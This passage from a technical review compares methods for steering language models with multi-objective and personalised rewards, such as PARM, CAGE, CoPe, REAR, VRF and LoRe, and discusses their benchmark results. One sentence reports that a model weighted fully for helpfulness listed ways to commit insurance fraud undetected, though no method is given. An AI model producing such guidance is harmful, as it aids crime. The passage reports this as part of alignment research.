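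The safety task uses prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, with helpfulness and harmlessness as the two dimensions. The reward models each have 7 billion parameters and learn from 8,000 examples. The table shows the areas reported for two base models, Alpaca-7B and Alpaca-65B, which have 7 and 65 billion parameters. MOD normally combines tuned versions of the base model, but here it uses tuned 7B models to steer the 65B base model.

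| Method | 7B base, Lin and colleagues | 7B base, *UniARM* | 65B base, Lin and colleagues | 65B base, *UniARM* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOD | 90.0 | 88.7 | 96.6 | – |
| GenARM | 99.3 | 97.7 | 114.8 | 111.7 |
| PARM | 113.4 | 109.0 | 121.7 | 120.9 |
| UniARM | – | 129.2 | – | 131.8 |

On the 7B base model, PARM's area is 14% larger than GenARM's, equivalent to extending the curve by about 7% in each direction. Some of this gain may come from longer training, since PARM was trained on the data twice and GenARM's models once. PARM's mean inner product was 2.59, compared with 0.80 for GenARM, but GenARM reached 1.78 in *UniARM*'s experiments. This measure therefore seems sensitive to the set-up. UniARM's improvement comes mostly from the scale and shift. Its area was still 123.5 without the overall loss.

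In one example, PARM was asked how to commit insurance fraud without getting caught. With all the weight on helpfulness, it listed ways to do it. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refused. With equal weights, it recommended filing accurate, well-documented claims and getting legal advice.

The assistant task adds humour as a third dimension, so the measure becomes a volume. Lin and colleagues used 1.1B reward models to steer a 7B base model, and PARM's volume was 82.1 against 44.4 for GenARM. The *UniARM* experiments used 7B reward models and a 13B base model, and the volumes were 97.4 for GenARM, 119.2 for PARM and 125.6 for UniARM. PARM's lead over GenARM was 85% in the first experiments and 22% in the second.

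Lin and colleagues describe PARM as $k$ times faster than GenARM, but this speedup applies only to the reward models. With the small reward models, PARM took 39 seconds to generate 512 tokens and GenARM took 48. The difference was presumably small because the base model accounted for most of the time. With the larger reward models, PARM took 8.7 seconds to generate 128 tokens and GenARM took 18.6.

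### Steering a larger model

Weak-to-strong guidance uses a small reward model to steer a large base model. The decoding formula uses only each model's next-token probabilities, so the models can differ in size as long as they divide text into the same tokens. The developer trains at most a few million parameters in the small model and none in the large one. Using one reward model instead of two saves a smaller share of the total computation when the base model is large. If computation is roughly proportional to model size, GenARM's two 7B models add about 22% to the computation of a 65B base model, and PARM's single model adds about 11%.

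The 7B reward models can steer the 65B model, but the larger base model improved the trade-off only a little. PARM's area rose from 113.4 to 121.7 and UniARM's from 129.2 to 131.8. The quality of the small model's rewards may limit the result, or the scoring may not measure what a larger model does better, such as knowing more facts. The results leave out the unsteered 65B model, so they don't show how much the steering adds.

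### Combining rewards as a game

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment*, propose an alternative to adding up the rewards. Their method, CAGE, borrows an economic model in which several parties each pay the same agent to act in their interest. The parties are the objectives and the agent is the base model. At each token, objective $j$ has a reward $q_j(a)$ for each candidate and can offer a payment $y_j(a)$ between 0 and $\alpha_j q_j(a)$. The base model then chooses with probability proportional to

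$$\pi_{\text{base}}(a\mid s)\,\exp\Big(\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_j y_j(a)\Big),$$

where a smaller $\tau$ means stronger steering. If the model chooses token $a$, objective $j$ gains $\alpha_j q_j(a)-y_j(a)$, so overpaying is wasteful. CAGE repeatedly computes each objective's best offer, given the others' latest offers, until the offers stop changing. It does this at every token for the 50 most probable candidates.

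Chen and colleagues prove that the game has a unique outcome, which is the policy that maximises

$$\sum_a\pi(a)\,Q(a)-J\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}})-J\,c(\pi), \qquad Q(a)=\sum_j\alpha_j q_j(a).$$

$J$ is the number of objectives and KL measures the distance from the base model. The penalty $c(\pi)$ depends on the token whose probability has fallen by the largest factor. The objectives' rewards appear only in $Q$, their weighted sum, so weighted rewards of 3 and 1 for a token have the same effect as 2 and 2. By the paper's own theorem, CAGE still adds up the rewards, and it differs from GenARM in how it limits departures from the base model.

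CAGE's reported results on the safety task are nevertheless much better. With the 7B base model, its area was 261, compared with 114 for MOD, 111 for GenARM and 103 for PARM. That is 129% above the next best, although Chen and colleagues put the gain at more than 200%. They also write that CAGE took its rewards from the same models that graded the responses, which would give it a large advantage over methods that had to learn from comparisons. CAGE+, which uses a single trained reward model like PARM's, reached 177. That comparison is fairer, and CAGE+ still beat the other three methods, but a better test of the game would be to compare it with a plain weighted sum of the same rewards, with its strength carefully tuned. On the assistant task, CAGE's volume was 7.26, barely above GenARM's 7.17.

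PARM also came below both GenARM and MOD in these results, reversing the earlier order. With the 65B base model, PARM again trailed GenARM, 222 to 262. Areas from different papers aren't directly comparable, because the reference points may differ, but if PARM's advantage were robust, the methods should still rank in the same order. So it is unclear whether training one reward model on all dimensions is better than training a separate model for each.

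CAGE can add a new dimension without retraining anything else if a reward for it already exists. Like GenARM, it can represent a new person only through the weights.

### Contrasting a user's model with a general one

A person's taste may not match any list of dimensions. Bu, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized LLM Decoding via Contrasting Personal Preference*, instead learn a reward from what one person has written. Their method, CoPe, has four steps:

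1. Tune a language model on a task, such as writing headlines, with other people's texts. This produces the general model.
2. Train a small LoRA addition on the user's own texts.
3. For each of the user's texts, generate three alternatives with the general model and find the one with the lowest implicit reward for this user. Then apply DPO, with the user's text as the chosen response and this alternative as the rejected one.
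4. During generation, choose the token with the highest value of

$$\log\pi_{\text{user}}(a\mid s)-c\,\log\pi_{\text{general}}(a\mid s),$$

considering only tokens that the user's model finds at least a tenth as probable as its favourite. The number $c$ sets the strength of the contrast. The score equals $(1-c)\log\pi_{\text{user}}$ plus $c$ times the log-ratio between the two models. Bu and colleagues set $c$ to 0.3 for short texts and 0.1 for long ones, so the user's model does most of the work and the log-ratio only adjusts it.

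Suppose a user often ends headlines with "(PHOTOS)". At the end of a headline, the user's model gives this word a probability of 30% and stopping 40%, while the general model gives them 5% and 45%. The user's model alone would stop. The contrast selects "(PHOTOS)" with $c=0.3$, but stops with $c=0.1$. In one of the paper's examples, CoPe added "(PHOTOS)", as the user had, while the user's model, before DPO and without the contrast, left it out.

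The general model has to be tuned for the task. When Bu and colleagues used the original, untuned model in the contrast for headlines, the results were worse than with either alternative they tried. A ratio against the untuned model rewards words that suit any headline as well as those typical of this user, whereas using the general model helps isolate what is typical of the user.

CoPe was tested with a 7B model on 100 users, using ROUGE-L to measure how closely the output matched what each user had written. ROUGE-L runs from 0 to 1 and is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. Averaged over five writing tasks, the score was 0.214 for the general model, 0.220 after tuning on the user's texts and 0.230 for the full method. For abstracts of academic papers, the contrast alone raised the score from 0.218 to 0.232, DPO alone to 0.230, and both together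 to 0.239. Gains on abstracts were larger with three other models, for example from 0.202 to 0.261 with Llama 3.1.

CoPe can extend to a new person without named dimensions or comparisons, but only after training on that person's texts. The 100 test users were the ones with the longest histories, so the results provide little evidence about people who have written only a few texts. CoPe also learns how people write, which may differ from what they like to read. A lawyer who writes long, careful emails may still want short answers from a chatbot.

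### Contrasting a model with and without the preference text

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *REAR*, need no tuned model. They compare the probabilities that one language model gives to a response with and without the preference text $p$ in its prompt:

$$S(y)=\sum_t\left[\log\pi(y_t\mid s_t)+\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid s_t,p)}{\pi(y_t\mid s_t)}\right].$$

The first term measures how well the response fits the question, and the log-ratio measures how much more probable the preference makes that response. With $\lambda=1$, the score is the model's log-probability with the preference in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues usually use $\lambda=20$.

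Suppose answer A has a log-probability of −40 without the preference and −42 with it, while answer B has −45 and −43. With $\lambda=1$, A scores −42 and B scores −43, so A wins. With $\lambda=20$, A scores −80 and B scores −5, so B wins. The method amplifies the effect of the preference text on the model's probabilities, so it also amplifies any error in how the model interprets that text.

The justification resembles the derivation behind DPO. Any language model can be described as the best policy for some reward, and adding the preference text changes that reward. Zhang and colleagues define the preference reward as the difference. This decomposition is always possible, so it isn't evidence that the difference reflects what the user wants. As in DPO, the log-ratios leave out terms that fully cancel only between finished responses to the same prompt, so REAR suits best-of-N better than choosing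 single tokens. The researchers also use REAR in a tree search that compares unfinished responses, which did well in practice even though the terms don't fully cancel there.

The table gives results for a 7B Qwen model. The first two tests, from the PrefEval benchmark, check whether the model respects a preference from earlier in the conversation, in one case when it writes an answer and in the other when it chooses one of four. The third, Multifaceted Bench, grades answers against criteria specific to each request. In self-judging, the model itself rates 16 candidate responses.

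| Method | Written answer | Choice of four | Multifaceted Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| One response, most probable tokens | 67.0 | 71.5 | 75.3 |
| Best of 16, self-judging | 69.0 | 74.7 | 76.1 |
| Best of 16, REAR | 74.1 | 78.2 | 76.3 |
| Tree search, REAR | 77.7 | 78.6 | 76.8 |

In a separate comparison, REAR chose better responses than an external 8B reward model on three of four tasks. Best-of-16 took 14 times as long as generating a single response, and the tree search took 48 times as long. As $\lambda$ rose, the responses followed the preference more closely but became less helpful.

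A maths test suggests that the content of the text matters. Best-of-16 accuracy was 82.6% with an instruction to check the work carefully and 81.8% with a brief instruction to solve the problem step by step. An instruction to act as a fiction writer gave 74.8%, about the same as the 74.6% for a single response with no added text. The effect of a relevant text on the model therefore provides useful information without any preference training.

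REAR can use any preference that someone can put into words, including a new dimension or a new person's description of their taste. It can't learn directly from a record of choices, and it depends on the model detecting the preference. When the conversation only hinted at the preference, the score for written answers was 12.0 without REAR and 19.1 at best with it. When 100 turns of other conversation separated a stated preference from the question, the scores were 4.0 and 7.2.

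## Tests on preferences and users not seen in training

A personalised reward model is most useful if it works for people and preferences missing from its training data. Researchers test this with new mixes of known qualities, new qualities, new people and new tasks. Success on one of these tests is only weak evidence of success on the others.

The table covers tests on held-out users. Each method first finds a new user's weights from some of their choices, keeping the shared part of the reward model fixed. The baseline is a shared model, an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model trained on everyone's choices and given no profile. Lee and colleagues tested VRF, which infers a user's weights with an encoder. *One Adapts to Any* reports the results for MRM, which starts every user from learned default weights. The figures are reward accuracy, with seen users first and unseen users second.

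| Dataset | Users | Choices from each new user | Method | Shared model | Personalised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most varied users | 2,000 simulated | 9 | VRF | 90.3% / 90.5% | 95.6% / 95.1% |
| PersonalLLM, least varied users | 2,000 simulated | 9 | VRF | 94.8% / 94.6% | 96.8% / 96.4% |
| Reddit TLDR | 40 real | 50 | VRF | 61.5% / 60.4% | 63.3% / 62.4% |
| Reddit TLDR | 40 real | 50 | MRM | 68.1% / 68.2% | 69.0% / 69.5% |
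| PRISM | 1,246 real | about 10 | VRF | 60.0% / 60.2% | 62.1% / 61.6% |
| PRISM | 1,287 real | half of about 6 conversations | MRM | 64.3% / 64.2% | 64.8% / 64.9% |

In every row, accuracy for unseen users is within about a point of accuracy for seen users. This is weak evidence that personalisation generalises, because the shared model, which has no information about any user, has a similarly small gap. The seen and unseen groups come from the same dataset, so they contain similar people. The personalised model's improvement over the shared one for unseen users is more informative. It is 4.6 points for the most varied simulated users and between 0.7 and 2.0 points for real people.

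### New mixes of known qualities

The simulated users come from PersonalLLM, a dataset in which every user is a weighted combination of ten existing reward models. Lee and colleagues create the users as follows:

1. Each of 9,402 prompts comes with eight responses, and all ten reward models score every response.
2. A random draw gives each user ten weights, none of them negative, that sum to 1.
3. The user's score for a response is the weighted sum of its ten scores.
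4. For each prompt, the user "chooses" the response with the highest score over the one with the lowest.

Each held-out user in this dataset is a new mix of ten tastes that also appear among the training users. The mixing weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter $\alpha$ controls how evenly they spread. In the most varied setting, $\alpha = 0.001$, the expected sum of the squared weights is $(1+\alpha)/(1+10\alpha)$, or 0.991. A user's largest weight can't be smaller than the sum of their squared weights, so on average more than 99% of a user's weight falls on a single reward model. This setting therefore has in effect ten kinds of user, and each new user has about 100 near-copies among the 1,000 training users.

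The shared model correctly predicts 90.5% of these users' choices. The ten reward models presumably tend to agree on the best and worst of eight responses, so knowing the user helps in only a minority of cases. VRF cuts the error from 9.5% to 4.9%. None of the four other personalised methods tested beat the shared model for unseen users in this setting. PReF, which fits the weights directly, reached 94.4% for seen users but only 81.1% for unseen ones. Each seen user had supplied 45 choices and each unseen user only 9, so PReF probably had too little data to estimate unseen users' weights well.

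PersonalLLM's simulated users also suit a factorised reward unusually well. VRF represents each user as a blend of eight shared rewards, with non-negative weights that sum to 1, and PersonalLLM builds its users the same way from ten reward models. If training recovers something close to those ten models, the weights can express any new user's preferences. The simulated users also apply the same weights to every prompt and never choose carelessly, while a real person may want a brief recipe but detailed tax advice, or may click on the wrong answer.

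UF-P-2 and UF-P-4, two of the datasets used to test P-TTT, are simpler still. Each simulated user cares about one quality that UltraFeedback rates, such as helpfulness or honesty, out of two in UF-P-2 and four in UF-P-4. The model has already seen each of these preferences in training, so it only has to work out from a new user's past choices which one applies. All of a user's choices follow from the same quality, which suits P-TTT because it adds up the differences between chosen and rejected responses.

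UF-P-2 is a better test than PersonalLLM in one respect, because general response quality does not help predict a user's choices. A reward model that was not given users' past choices was right on only 48% to 50% of the pairs it was trained on. Wang and colleagues report that P-TTT beat the best competing methods by up to 5.85 points. That gain is larger than any in the table, but guessing gives 50% on this task, so P-TTT could still make many wrong predictions.

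PAD's training labels already included combinations of helpful, harmless and humorous, so its tests with several preferences at once did not involve new mixes. The reward scores show that even a known mix is difficult. When Chen and colleagues asked for all three qualities together, PAD raised the humour score on the first set of prompts from −0.93 to 0.75, compared with 1.50 when humour was the only preference. Harmlessness hardly changed, from 0.83 to 0.85, and helpfulness fell from 1.06 to 0.96. On the HelpSteer2 prompts, helpfulness fell from 0.56 to 0.36. The researchers could have tested new mixes by training on single qualities only and then asking for combinations.

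### Qualities that no training label names

Chen and colleagues also tested PAD on three qualities that they describe as unseen in training: expert, informative and creative. They paired these with the opposites preliminary, concise and factual, respectively. Choosing one quality from each pair gives eight combinations, such as "expert, informative, and creative". They used PAD, preference prompting and MetaAligner to generate answers to the prompts from the earlier *Personalized soups*, and used GPT-4 to compare these answers with the base model's.

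PAD had the highest win rate for all eight combinations. If the three methods were equally good and the eight results independent, this would happen about once in 6,600 tries. The results aren't independent, because the combinations share prompts and many words, but such a consistent lead is unlikely to be luck. PAD could still have led for reasons other than generalising to new qualities.

Most of the qualities tested weren't very new. The training labels included verbosity, which is close to "informative", complexity, which is close to "expert", and correctness and truthfulness, which are close to "factual". Only "creative" has no near equivalent. The paper's template for adding a preference to a prompt uses "expert and comprehensive" as its example. If that example came from the training data, "expert" wasn't unseen, but it may be only an illustration.

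The opposites are a better test because, if training on verbosity taught PAD to prefer the longer response, "concise" requires it to reverse that ranking. The paper prints one pair of answers for "preliminary, concise, and factual", to a question about what to do on a four-day visit to Okinawa. The prompted base model and PAD each wrote a list of five suggestions, about 180 words long, and PAD added a closing line wishing the visitor a good trip. GPT-4 rated the two answers equally concise and preferred PAD's because it gave more detail, even though the user had asked for a concise answer.

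The result was similar for "expert, informative, and creative", where the question was whether a boy and a girl can be just best friends. GPT-4 found little creativity in either answer and slightly preferred PAD's for its depth. Two examples can't show how GPT-4 judged the rest, but they fit the earlier pattern, in which it gave more weight to general standards for a good answer than to the requested quality. A judge biased towards detail could favour PAD under all eight combinations, including the four that ask for concise answers.

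The choice of baselines may also have helped PAD. The comparison used a ready-made version of MetaAligner named after HH-RLHF, the dialogue dataset behind only one part of PAD's training data, so PAD had probably been trained on more kinds of preference. Preference prompting involved no preference training beyond any the base model had already received.

A stronger test would be to retrain PAD without the verbosity and complexity labels, then ask for concise or expert answers. A word count could measure conciseness. The existing experiment is reasonable evidence that PAD can respond to new words for qualities related to those in training. The evidence that it can handle an unfamiliar quality comes mostly from "creative", which the experiment always combined with two other preferences.

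### New people

PRISM and Reddit TLDR contain real people's choices, so a held-out user may differ from the training users in ways that no set of weights can describe. For PRISM, Lee and colleagues used a demographically balanced subset of participants and paired the highest-rated response in each exchange with the lowest-rated one. Each new user supplied about ten pairs for adaptation and about nine more for testing. The MRM evaluation instead kept participants with at least six conversations and split each new user's data evenly between adaptation and testing.

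Reddit TLDR comes from summarisation research in which annotators picked the better of two summaries of a Reddit post. Both teams left out annotators with fewer than 50 judgements and kept 40, half of them for testing. Each annotator judged thousands of pairs, about 3,750 on average in MRM's version, so the tests can measure accuracy for each person quite precisely. But 20 people are a small sample for conclusions about new users in general. They were also judging summaries for a research project, so some differences between them may reflect how they understood the task rather than what they like to read.

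The choice of shared reward model seems to matter more than personalisation. On PRISM, the shared model's accuracy for unseen users was 60.2% in the VRF tests and 64.2% in the MRM tests. This four-point gap is nearly three times the most that either method gained from personalisation on this dataset. The two teams prepared the data differently, but the underlying models probably explain much of the gap. VRF started from a general language model with 0.6 billion parameters, while MRM used the internal representations of Skywork-Reward, an 8-billion-parameter reward model already trained on a large set of other preferences. Size alone probably doesn't explain the difference, since enlarging VRF's language model from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters raised its accuracy on PRISM by only 0.7 points.

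The MRM rows in the table use the first version of Skywork-Reward, and the shared model appears to use it too. With the second version, MRM reached 65.2% accuracy for unseen users on PRISM and 69.8% on Reddit TLDR. The paper's main claims use these higher figures, but the extra accuracy comes from a better starting model rather than better knowledge of the user.

Even the remaining improvement may not come entirely from personalisation. MRM describes each user by two weights, so users differ only in how they balance two shared rewards, and adding more shared rewards brought no noticeable gain. During training, MRM adapts to each user in a single step, with a learning rate of 0.001 on PRISM. It uses Adam, a standard optimiser whose first step changes each weight by about the learning rate, however large the error is. If MRM adapted to new users in the same way, each weight moved by only about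 0.001, too little to change many rankings unless the starting weights were also tiny. The gain would then come mostly from better default weights and shared rewards, which help all users.

Accuracy for new users rose steadily as they supplied more choices, so adaptation must have had some effect. But the learned starting point also mattered. When it was removed and each user's weights were trained independently, accuracy for unseen users fell from 64.9% to 63.1%, below the shared model's 64.2%.

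VRF shows a similar pattern. Lee and colleagues varied the number of choices from each new PRISM user between one and nine. VRF's lead over PAL, its closest competitor, was largest with a single choice, at 1.9 points. They credit the shared rewards, which let a user with little data benefit from what the model learned about others. That is plausible, but one choice reveals little about a person, so most of the lead probably comes from a better guess about the typical user. VRF's training loss also had a large effect. When the loss did not correct for uncertain reward gaps but the method for inferring the weights stayed the same, accuracy for unseen users was 58.1%, two points below the shared model.

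Accuracy depends only on which response gets the higher score, while the average Bradley-Terry loss also shows whether the size of the reward gap makes sense. A model that gave every pair a 50% chance would have a loss of $\ln 2$, or 0.693. On Reddit TLDR with 150 training pairs per user, VRF ranked about 63% of pairs correctly, yet its loss was 0.720 because its confident mistakes raised the loss more than its correct predictions lowered it. The shared model's loss was slightly higher, at 0.728. On PRISM, VRF's loss was 0.635, compared with 0.686 for the shared model. Best-of-N uses only the ranking, so overconfidence does no harm there, but RLHF and reward-guided decoding also depend on the size of the gap.

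The two papers also report conflicting results for the competing methods. In Lee and colleagues' tests on unseen PRISM users, PAL was slightly more accurate than the shared model (60.8% against 60.2%), but in the MRM tests it was clearly less accurate (61.4% against 64.2%). Neither paper compares VRF with MRM, so we can't tell which is better for new users. VRF adapts faster than methods that fit the weights step by step. It computes a new user's weights in 0.6 milliseconds, while PAL, LoRe and PReF take between 83 and 114 milliseconds. These times exclude running the language model on the user's choices, which every method has to do.

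Methods that read the user's history as text also gain little on PRISM. P-GenRM's improvement over a shared reward model was much smaller there than on Chatbot Arena. Since methods with such different designs all have this problem, the data are probably a large part of the cause. A few ratings from each participant may not contain enough information about that person's taste, and some ratings are bound to be careless or inconsistent.

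All these new users also came from the same pool as the training users, recruited in the same way and given the same kind of task. A company that trained its reward model on one country's users and then launched in another would face a harder problem, because the shared rewards might not cover what the new users care about.

### A new task for general reward models

In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested whether 24 reward models, none of them personalised, could identify which of several good answers fits a particular request. They used 1,097 sets of responses covering chat, writing, reasoning and safety.

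Each set contains four responses to one original prompt. They differ in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure, with five levels on each scale. Any two style profiles in a set differ by at least 8 levels, added across the five scales, out of a possible 20. A language model then reads all four responses and writes four new requests, each suited to only one of them. In a set about the meaning of "armed robbery", for example, a request for a precise legal definition goes with a short, formal response, while a request for an explanation at a community safety workshop for teenagers goes with a long, casual one. Every request comes in three phrasings.

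This design includes a reversal test like the one with the mortgage answers, so a reward model that ignores the request gets exactly 50% of the pairs right. It also ranks the same response first for all four requests, which is correct for one of them, so its top choice is right 25% of the time. The table compares this baseline with some of the tested models. The last column shows how often a model ranked the responses the same way for all three phrasings.

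| Reward model | Correct pairs | Correct choice of four | Same ranking for all phrasings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any model that ignores the request | 50% | 25% | 100% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion parameters | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, ranking all four together | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B as a verifier | 66.8% | 43.8% | 34.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, scoring one at a time | 58.1% | 34.6% | 40.0% |
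| DeepSeek-V3.2, scoring one at a time | 52.5% | 29.2% | 42.3% |

The best models use the request, but half the time they pick a response written for a different one. Despite having 235 billion parameters, Qwen3-235B was about as accurate as the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, and rephrasing the request changed Qwen3-235B's ranking much more often. Models that score responses one at a time may lose some accuracy because the test counts ties as wrong. Even the best 8-billion-parameter reward model got only 66% of pairs right on maths and code, compared with 73% on chat. Zhou and Li suggest this is because correct solutions leave less room for differences in style.

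Zhou and Li compared an explicit reward model with an implicit reward, the kind PAD uses, using two versions of Tulu 3, an openly available 8-billion-parameter language model. The explicit reward model was right on 62.7% of pairs and picked the correct response out of four 39.3% of the time. The implicit reward from the DPO version scored 55.4% and 31.1%, not far above a model that ignores the request. Unlike PAD, the DPO version had no special training on style preferences, so PAD could do better. But the result adds to the evidence that implicit rewards are less accurate than explicit ones, in this case when the preference varies.

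RMGAP contains no individual users. The preference is part of the request, and the language model that wrote the request was given the matching response, so the clues are probably clearer than in ordinary conversation. Language models also wrote all the responses, although the researchers checked a fifth of the sets by hand. A reward model could score well by following clear requests about style and still be unable to infer a preference from someone's past choices.

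## Whether better reward scores produce text that suits the user

Reward accuracy measures how well a reward model ranks responses that already exist. Users benefit only if the reward also leads a language model to write better text for them, and high accuracy doesn't guarantee that. A reward model can rank finished responses well but score unfinished ones inaccurately, or its scores can be too weak to change the base model's choice of words.

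Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested LoRe, PReF, PAL, VPL and several simpler methods in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*. They trained reward models on one set of users, adapted them to new users and used ARGS to steer base models with up to 7 billion parameters.

### Ranking with the score that steers the text

ARGS uses a combined score, which is the base model's log-probability plus the reward. Policy accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which this score is higher for the response the user preferred. If the reward is 0.3 higher for the preferred response but the base model's log-probability is 0.5 higher for the other one, the pair counts as correct for reward accuracy but wrong for policy accuracy.

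The first dataset was a version of Reddit TLDR with 10 training users and 31 new ones. Rezk and colleagues describe its preferences as binary and stylistic. If the users fall into two opposite groups, that would explain why accuracy is much higher here than in the VRF and MRM tests. The table gives results for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the largest base model used on this dataset.

| Method | Reward accuracy | Policy accuracy |
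|---|---|---|
| LoRe | 82.6% | 81.0% |
| Separate small network for each user | 76.8% | 55.1% |
| Shared reward model | 73.7% | 60.3% |
| VPL | 68.7% | 60.7% |
| PReF | 65.3% | 49.7% |
| GenARM | 53.7% | 62.6% |
| Base model alone | – | 64.6% |

LoRe's policy accuracy was 81% with all three sizes of base model, 16 to 20 points above the base model alone, so a personalised reward can stay accurate after ARGS combines it with the base model's probabilities. No other method beat the base model alone. Using a separate network for each user gave a reward accuracy of 77%, but the combined score was only slightly better than chance. One likely reason is that, as Rashid and colleagues pointed out, training on whole responses leaves the scores of fragments undetermined. PAL had the highest reward accuracy, 87%, but Rezk and colleagues report that it doesn't support this kind of decoding.

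Across the eight methods, the Kendall correlation between reward accuracy and policy accuracy was 0.31 for the smallest base model and 0.08 and 0.09 for the larger two. At 0.08, the two measures rank 54% of pairs of methods in the same order, and at 0.31, about 66%. Reward accuracy was a poor guide to which method would steer best. But with so few methods, two unrelated measures would often have a correlation of 0.3 in either direction by chance, so these results don't rule out a moderate relationship.

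On PRISM, no personalised method matched the shared reward model even at ranking finished responses. The shared model ranked 77.9% of pairs correctly, compared with 74.3% for PReF, 68.3% for VPL, 65.9% for LoRe and 52.8% for the weakest method. Each percentage matches a whole number of correct answers out of 417, or three runs of 139 pairs, so the test probably used one pair from each of the 139 new users. With so few pairs, PReF's deficit could be chance, but LoRe's 12-point deficit is harder to explain by chance. The shared model also came first on the full test set.

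Rezk and colleagues emphasise that VPL had the highest policy accuracy on PRISM despite its lower reward accuracy. It led only with the two smaller base models, and by at most two points. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the shared reward model was ahead, at 64.5% against VPL's 63.8%.

Bose and colleagues reported that LoRe outperformed a shared reward model, but according to Rezk and colleagues, LoRe's released code doesn't reproduce that gain. Their own version of the same set-up reached nearly the same accuracy as the original (55.59% against 55.55%), which makes a mistake on their side less likely. This is one team's account, and LoRe's success on TLDR suggests that the method can work when users differ in a simple way. VRF and MRM beat a shared model for new PRISM users, though only slightly.

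### Comparing the output with the user's own text

Rezk and colleagues built Pref-LaMP from researchers' abstracts and paper titles to test newly written text. The reward models learned from 485 authors and then adapted to 126 others. In each training pair, the chosen title is the author's own and the rejected title comes from a similar paper by someone else. In the test, the steered base model writes a title for an abstract, and Rezk and colleagues compare it with the author's own title.

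Their main measure, ROUGE-1, combines the share of the generated title's words that appear in the real title with the share of the real title's words that appear in the generated one. Suppose the author wrote "Distributed Partial Clustering". The title "Partial Clustering in Distributed Systems" contains all three words and adds two, so it scores 75 out of 100. "Clustering Data with Many Outliers in Parallel" might suit the author just as well, but it shares only one word and scores 20.

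The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter base model. In the last column, each method's own reward model compares that method's titles with those of the unsteered base model.

| Method | Reward accuracy | Policy accuracy | ROUGE-1 | Wins by its own reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRe | 65.6% | 71.0% | 46.0 | 73.7% |
| PReF | 51.5% | 70.0% | 45.8 | 55.5% |
| VPL | 43.6% | 67.8% | 37.6 | 48.4% |
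| Shared reward model | 85.0% | 69.1% | 46.0 | 99.9% |
| Shared reward model, averaging over tokens | 84.7% | 78.4% | 38.9 | 84.4% |
| GenARM | 83.9% | 72.1% | 45.2 | 99.8% |
| Base model, no steering | – | – | 45.5 | – |
| Random examples in the prompt | – | – | 47.4 | – |
| Retrieved examples in the prompt | – | – | 48.9 | – |

LoRe and the shared reward model differed by almost 20 points in reward accuracy, but the titles generated with them scored the same. The titles generated with PReF scored nearly as well, even though it ranked pairs at about chance level. VPL's low average probably comes from one failed run, since its results varied greatly between runs.

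The way the pairs were made may explain why accuracy mattered so little. A rejected title describes a different paper, so a reward model can often pick the right title by matching it to the abstract, without knowing anything about the author. That would explain why the shared reward model was right 85% of the time. The base model can already write a title on the right topic, so a reward that is good at matching topics adds little. Rezk and colleagues had a good reason to use other people's titles, because simple classifiers could recognise titles written by a language model in an earlier version, but the resulting pairs are a weak test of personal preference.

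The scores of LoRe, the shared reward model and a third method are also suspiciously close, within 0.05 points of one another at every size of base model. Three different rewards would be unlikely to produce such similar scores if they changed the text substantially. The steering was probably too weak to change many words, and the half-point gain over the unsteered model may come from something the methods share, such as a decoding setting. If so, the experiment is little evidence of what an accurate reward could do with stronger steering. The shared reward model that averages over tokens did change the titles noticeably, but it made them worse. Its ROUGE-1 score was more than six points below the unsteered model's, even though it had the highest policy accuracy of the ARGS methods.

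The last column shows why a method shouldn't be judged by its own reward model. With its own reward model as the judge, GenARM won 99.8% to 100% of comparisons at every model size. Yet at 7 billion parameters, its titles were slightly further from the ones the authors wrote than the unsteered model's titles. Such high win rates confirm only that steering raised the reward it was meant to raise.

Reward accuracy, policy accuracy and win rate did not predict ROUGE-1. Their Kendall correlations with it were all slightly negative, between −0.19 and −0.02. These values are weak evidence, because many of the methods differ by less than a point and their order is partly noise.

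### Examples in the prompt

In-context learning did better than any reward model once the base model was large enough. This method puts examples of the user's earlier work in the prompt, and the base model imitates them without training. With retrieval, a search first finds the examples most relevant to the new request. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores on Pref-LaMP.

| Base model size | No steering | Best reward method | Retrieved examples |
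|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 40.3 | 41.4 | 40.0 |
| 1.5 billion | 43.8 | 45.5 | 44.0 |
| 3 billion | 44.9 | 45.2 | 46.8 |
| 7 billion | 45.5 | 46.0 | 48.9 |

The reward methods were better below 3 billion parameters because models that small made poor use of the examples. At 7 billion, retrieved examples were 2.9 points ahead. Rezk and colleagues put the advantage at 3 to 5 points in their summary, which is more than their results support. The advantage grew with model size and would probably be larger for current models, although these experiments can't confirm that.

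Some of the gain may be unrelated to preference. Randomly chosen examples added 2.0 points to the 7-billion-parameter model's score, compared with 3.4 for retrieved examples. Examples show the model what a paper title looks like, and an author's earlier titles often contain technical terms that the new one needs. Putting another author's titles on the same topic in the prompt would help show how much of the gain is personal.

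Pref-LaMP also suits in-context learning unusually well, because the user's history consists of the same kind of text the model has to write. Chatbot users leave many questions and perhaps some choices between answers, but they rarely write the answer they would have liked. A chatbot would have to infer their preferences from this less direct evidence, as reward models that use past choices try to do.

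The experiments were also limited to reward models with at most half a billion parameters, and larger ones might give better guidance. Rezk and colleagues left out best-of-N because they considered it too slow, so they didn't test whether the same rewards would work better for choosing among finished titles. A title is only about ten words long, which leaves little room for preferences about explanation, humour or values.

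### PAD on users' own writing

Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CARD*, compared PAD with in-context learning on longer texts and a newer base model, Qwen3-8B. They retrained PAD with each user's own text as the chosen response and the base model's unpersonalised text as the rejected one. GPT-5.2 summarised each user's past writing, and PAD's reward model received that summary as the user's preference. For in-context learning, they retrieved four of the user's past texts and put them in the base model's prompt. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores out of 100, with their own method, CARD, in the last column.

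| Task | No personalisation | PAD | Four retrieved texts | CARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News headlines | 14.6 | 15.8 | 17.8 | 21.8 |
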